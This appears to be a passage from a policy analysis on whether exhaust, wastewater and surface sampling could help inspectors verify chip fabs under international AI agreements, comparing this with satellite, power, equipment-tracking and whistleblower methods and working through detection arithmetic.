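Emissions are much easier to attribute when inspectors are on site, because they know which fab's exhaust they are sampling. But on-site inspectors can also count machines, track wafers and read production records, so chemical sampling is worthwhile only if it adds to that evidence. It would probably help verify that a fab is completely shut down, but would be much less useful for checking how much a working fab produces.

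### What the proposals rely on

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the policies in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Its tables, which are the source of the counts below, have no category for chemical emissions. The satellite, power and intelligence methods they list are mainly for finding hidden data centres, though most would also work for fabs.

| Method | Proposals that include it, out of eight |
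|---|---|
| Tracking chip production | 6 |
| Satellite surveillance | 6 |
| Monitoring power consumption | 5 |
| Protecting whistleblowers | 5 |
| Human intelligence and interviews | 4 |
| Inspecting fabs | 3 |
| Export controls on chipmaking equipment | 2 |
| Sampling exhaust, wastewater or surfaces | No such category |

Koopmanschap and Barten merged similar policies, so a broader category could include a chemical method that isn't listed separately. But three of the underlying texts discuss fabs in some detail, and none of those passages proposes chemical sampling.

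*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes finding fabs by looking for "visual and thermal signatures" from above and searching customs and financial records for suspicious purchases. Inspectors at a fab would estimate its maximum output from its floor area and number of lithography machines. They would also take sample chips, some half-finished, to check the design.

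*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds informants, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits, and estimates that fab inspections could be ready in under a year. It also suggests using geophysical sensors to detect underground construction. The branch of intelligence work that uses these sensors also analyses samples of gases, liquids and solids, but the report does not suggest sampling to find fabs.

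*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a technical body that would monitor AI chips from fabrication to installation and halt production wherever it could not track them. Even member states would need the executive council's unanimous consent to transfer AI chipmaking equipment to each other. One precedent is the 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed inspections of former missile factories for thirteen years. Inspectors could watch the gates continuously, and weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a missile. AI chips are harder to check this way because their function is not obvious from the outside.

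Baker's 2023 report, which is not one of the eight, comes closest to an exception. He suggests monitoring fabs' purchases of chipmaking materials, which would presumably include process gases. But he also writes that environmental sampling has "no obvious analogues for AI". That is a fair description of data centres, which release little besides heat and generator exhaust, but less so of fabs.

### Why a secret fab is the less urgent problem

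Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can currently make frontier AI chips in a covert fab, because the fab would be too large and complex to build in secret. It would also depend on very few suppliers. Besides ASML's machines, it would need high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins this memory to the logic chips.

They expect this to remain true for some years. If dangerous AI systems came to need much less computing power, a smaller and simpler fab might be enough. They argue that the data centres running the chips would by then be even smaller than the fab and harder to find.

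The argument is weaker for a state that can make its own equipment. The draft agreement acknowledges that China's emerging domestic supply chain already produces some notable AI chips. It also defines "advanced" chips as those made with a 28-nanometre process or better. Chipmakers can reach 28 nanometres without EUV, so the definition covers many more fabs than the few that make frontier AI chips. Most of the fabs covered are commercial plants in well-known locations, and inspectors would mainly want to know what was happening inside.

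### Four tasks on site

Inspectors might use chemical sampling for four tasks, each requiring a different measurement. Nobody appears to have tested any of these uses at a fab for arms control purposes.

| Task | Measurement | Result that would count | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that a fab is shut down | Stack monitor | For weeks, no more NF3 or CF4 in the exhaust than in the air entering the building | Exhaust that bypasses the monitor |
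| Check declared output | Gas accounts | More gas used than the declared wafers could need | Uncertain gas use per wafer |
| Find an undeclared production line | Wastewater from separate drains | Fluoride and developer chemicals in a drain that should carry neither | A hidden line that shares the declared fab's drains |
| Show that a cleared building once held a fab | Surface swipes | Several chipmaking metals together, well above their levels in comparable buildings | Thorough cleaning, or residue from other industries |

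### Confirming a shutdown

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, would use satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a fab had closed. They see no technological obstacle to this. One plan they describe is a worldwide moratorium on new AI chips, which they expect rival states could easily verify for themselves.

Electricity monitoring works well for confirming a shutdown if the operator switches everything off. But an operator who hopes to reopen may keep the clean room's fans and air conditioning running to protect the machines, and fans and air conditioning account for a large share of a fab's power use. A fab on standby might therefore use about as much electricity as one working at low volume. Inspectors could distinguish the two by sampling the exhaust for NF3, which the fans don't use.

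The fab in the earlier worked example releases 0.80 tonnes of CF4 a year. If all of it leaves through one stack carrying 50 cubic metres of air a second, the exhaust contains about 140 parts per billion of CF4. An instrument that just met the US standard of 20 parts per billion would miss the CF4 if the fab ran at less than about 14% of its normal output.

Inspectors could do much better by sending flasks of exhaust to a laboratory with a Medusa. If the fab ran at a thousandth of its normal output, its exhaust would still contain about 140 parts per trillion of CF4 on top of the 90 or so already in the outside air.

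Emissions may continue for a while after production stops, as workers purge pipes and empty cylinders. Fluorinated cooling liquids and the SF6 in electrical switchgear could leak for much longer. Inspectors should therefore concentrate on NF3 and CF4, and allow some time after a shutdown before treating a positive reading as a violation.

An operator could also send exhaust through a duct that inspectors don't know about. To check for this, inspectors could release a known amount of harmless tracer gas inside the building. If they released 100 grams and only 70 grams passed the monitor, some of the air must be leaving another way.

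Seals on the gas valves and lithography machines would probably be cheaper than a stack monitor, which could serve as a backup if somebody defeated the seals. The monitor would not help if the fab were allowed to stay open to make other chips, because the fab would still release the same gases.

### Checking declared output

Suppose a fab declares that it processes 240,000 wafers a year. Auditors estimate that each wafer takes 400 grams of NF3, give or take 20%, so they expect the fab to use about 96 tonnes a year, within a range of 77 to 115. If the fab secretly processes another 24,000 wafers, 10% more than it declares, its gas use rises to about 106 tonnes, which is still well within that range. An honest fab that needed 440 grams per wafer would use the same amount, so auditors cannot establish from the gas accounts alone that the extra wafers exist.

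If the 20% is one standard deviation, hidden production would have to exceed about 40% of declared output before auditors could detect it at two standard deviations. To detect hidden production of 10% by the same standard, they would have to know gas use per wafer to within 5%.

A longer record would not solve this, because an error in the estimate of gas per wafer would persist over time. Checking several gases helps only if their errors are independent. Four gases with independent errors of 20% would give a combined error of 10%, and it would take sixteen to reach 5%. In practice the errors would be correlated, because the fab's use of every gas depends on which chips it is making.

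The auditors could get a better estimate by watching the fab process a known number of wafers. But an operator who planned to cheat could vent extra gas during the trial. If this raised the measured figure from 400 to 440 grams per wafer, the fab could later make 10% more wafers than it declared and its accounts would still balance.

Stack emissions are an even worse measure of output because abatement changes them. Fluoride in the wastewater comes partly from hydrofluoric acid. The 24,000 hidden wafers would add about 7.7 tonnes of fluorine a year. If the acid contributed another 80 tonnes and auditors knew that figure to within 10%, the uncertainty of 8 tonnes would be larger than the amount added by the hidden wafers.

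Simpler evidence would be more precise. Every finished wafer starts as a blank one, so auditors can compare purchases and stocks of blanks with declared output. They can also use lithography machines to set a ceiling, as Wasil and colleagues suggest. Suppose an EUV machine exposes 150 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time, and each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures. In a year of 8,760 hours, one machine can handle:

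150 × 8,760 × 0.8 / 20 ≈ 53,000 wafers

Five machines could handle about 263,000, so a fab that declared 240,000 could hide only about 10% more. That limit is tighter than the one from the gas accounts, though it depends on the assumed speed and number of exposures. Baker suggests measuring the machines' actual use with instruments on them or on their power supplies, and monitoring the gates for undeclared shipments of chips.

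Production records can be even more detailed, because a modern fab's software logs each batch of wafers at every step. The blogger nacicankaya argues in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that TSMC has a record of every AI chip it has made. The blogger also favours publishing a hash, a short digital fingerprint that would expose later changes to the data, before the stakes become very high.

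Records can also show what kind of chip the fab made, which gas use can't. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that foundries know a lot about their customers' designs. Independent laboratories can also take finished chips apart to check. An agreement would probably limit the number of chips rather than wafers, and that number can change while gas use stays the same. If a wafer has room for 60 large chips and the share that work rises from 60% to 70%, the fab gets 42 working chips from it instead of 36.

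Inspectors could instead watch everything in person. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, companies used to have employees watch a production run and follow the chips to their destination, but this was expensive and open to abuse.

### Finding an undeclared production line

An operator might hide extra machines in a building beside the fab that the state had declared as offices or a warehouse. If those machines processed the 24,000 hidden wafers, their 7.7 tonnes of fluorine a year would come to about 21 kg a day. If the building discharged 500 cubic metres of wastewater a day, that water would contain about 42 milligrams of fluoride per litre, many times the usual level in tap water. TMAH, the chemical that develops the resist, would be even harder to explain in an office building's wastewater.

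Inspectors might find nothing unusual at the site's final outfall. Treatment removes most of the fluoride, and operators adjust the treatment to keep the water within permit limits, so the concentration could stay the same even with a hidden production line running. Inspectors would have to sample individual drains before the water is treated. An automatic sampler would be better than a single bottle, which might miss an intermittent discharge.

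The operator could defeat this check by connecting the hidden line to the declared fab's drains and exhaust. The extra waste would then be mixed into the fab's total, and inspectors would again depend on an uncertain estimate of gas or fluoride per wafer. The operator could also remove the waste by tanker.

If inspectors can enter the building, looking around is probably better than sampling, because a production line needs a clean room, gas pipes and many large machines. Baker would have inspectors compare the layout with declared plans to find secret rooms, search for undeclared machines, and watch the gates for new machines. Drain samples would be more useful if the host kept a building closed, or if the site had so many buildings that inspectors had to choose which to search.

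### Recognising a former fab

Once a fab's machines are gone, ventilation soon clears any remaining process gas. Residues could last longer in ducts and drains and under floors. Uranium particles survived attempts to clear buildings at Kalaye and Turquzabad, but residues from a fab might not be as easy to recognise.

The fab in the earlier example puts 0.7 kg of hafnium a year into one insulating layer. If a ten-thousandth of that ended up spread over 1,000 square metres of ducts and other surfaces, a 10 cm by 10 cm swipe could pick up as much as 0.7 micrograms. Ten milligrams of ordinary dust contains about 0.05 micrograms of hafnium, so the residue would stand out clearly. If cleaning removed 99% of the residue, the swipe could pick up only 0.007 micrograms, less than the amount in the dust that settled afterwards.

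Unlike a particle of enriched uranium, a trace of hafnium or cobalt could have many origins. Investigators would want to find several metals together, preferably with PFAS in the drains or enriched boron in the ducts. They would also need samples from known former fabs, display factories and electronics workshops for comparison, and nobody seems to have collected a suitable set. Even a good match would not show when the fab had operated, and the traces might have come from second-hand equipment stored in the building.

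A fab's structure may be better evidence than its dust, because many fabs have perforated clean-room floors and heavy foundations that protect the machines from vibration, and these are much harder to remove. Investigators could also check old satellite images and electricity records, and interview former employees. The draft agreement would reduce the need for such investigations, because its technical body would oversee the closure or conversion of every monitored fab.

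### Protecting trade secrets

Measurements that help inspectors could also help a fab's competitors. Detailed stack readings could show how often the fab cleans its chambers and which gases it combines. Combining gas readings with wafer counts would reveal something about its recipes, and a swipe sample might pick up a material the company had not announced. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, treats this as part of a wider trade-off between transparency and security, since states may believe that the openness needed to prove compliance makes them less secure.

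Managed access lets a host protect sensitive information while inspectors carry out their checks. Under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, a state can ask for arrangements that protect commercial secrets, as long as inspectors can still reach a credible conclusion. During a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host can ask inspectors to test samples only for the presence or absence of listed chemicals. A laboratory could similarly test swipes from a fab for an agreed list of metals and report only whether they are present.

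This means inspectors might miss something nobody thought to put on the list, such as the traces that exposed Iraq's calutrons. Inspectors also have little experience with the hardest cases. Scher notes that the convention allows short-notice challenge inspections that a state cannot refuse, but that no state has ever used this right.

Taiwan might be unable to join an agreement because many governments do not recognise it as a state. It is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty for the same reason, but it accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States. The draft agreement suggests a similar arrangement for chips.

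A monitor sealed in a tamper-evident case could limit what inspectors learn. It could measure the exhaust continuously but report each day only whether NF3 had exceeded an agreed level. This suits a shutdown check, which needs only a yes or no. To check output, the device would have to combine gas measurements, wafer counts and the company's confidential figures for gas per wafer, and report only whether they were consistent. This would keep those figures secret but not improve their accuracy.

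Both sides would have to trust the sampling device. The host might suspect that it stored more data than agreed, and inspectors might suspect that the host was feeding it clean air. Inspectors could bring several identical devices and let the host choose one to take apart and another to install. The inspectors could then test the installed one at random times with gas of a known concentration.

Other proposals limit who sees the data or how much they see. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) suggests neutral verification bodies and privacy-preserving data sharing, though it mainly addresses chip tampering. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a small group of experts under strict security could review chip designs. For data centres, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025)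 suggests inspecting only randomly chosen chips or racks. Inspectors at a fab could similarly sample only randomly chosen drains and exhaust ducts.

### A cheap cross-check, or an unnecessary one?

Chemical sampling could be a cheap check on other evidence. Flasks, flow meters and laboratory time would cost little compared with an EUV machine, and US fabs already have to keep gas invoices and abatement logs. An operator who falsified production records would also have to make gas deliveries, wafer purchases and fluoride waste match them.

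Gas accounts are not an independent check on production records if the same company writes both. Suppose an operator has a 20% chance of getting false production records past inspectors and a 50% chance of getting past the gas check. If the two are unrelated, the chance of getting past both is 10%. If any forgery that gets past inspectors also gets past the gas check, the chance stays at 20%. Inspectors would therefore need their own meters, or delivery records directly from the gas supplier.

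False alarms would also add to the cost. If inspectors investigated every fab that used at least 20% more gas than expected, and 20% was one standard deviation, they would investigate about one honest fab in six.

The main argument against chemical sampling is that tracking equipment and chips would make it unnecessary. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every new AI chip from fabrication to installation and, by default, refusing exports of chipmaking equipment to places outside the agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) goes further for the production of trusted security processors, suggesting that chipmaking machines could be locked to one approved design and that an international representative would have to authorise any change. If all this worked, inspectors would know where the important machines were and what they were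 making, and gas measurements would add little.

Tracking is easiest for new machines from a few suppliers, and harder for older lithography machines, which many companies own and sell second-hand. Knowing where a machine is also doesn't show whether it has been running. Locks and electronic logs could show that, but a state might try to defeat them, and the same paper discusses how somebody might compromise several machines without the overseers noticing. Chemical sampling could provide a separate check, because an etching machine releases gas when it runs even if its log is falsified.

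Monitoring the exhaust as well as the machines would be useful at a fab that is supposed to be closed, because the operator would have to explain any sustained release of process gas. At a working fab, exhaust monitoring would be poorly suited to detecting small amounts of hidden production, because the error in the gas estimate could easily be larger than the extra emissions.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also questions whether the raw materials for chips are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. NF3 certainly isn't specific enough, which would seriously hinder a search for a secret fab based on gas sales across a country. This lack of specificity matters less at a known fab, where inspectors already know what the gas is for.

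People may be a better source of evidence than gas or equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as three separate ways to check compliance, and describes the first two as relatively simple to set up. One engineer could tell inspectors which building held a hidden production line and which chips it made. However, whistleblowing depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well the people questioned can lie. Exhaust and drain samples could still provide evidence if nobody at the fab was willing to talk.
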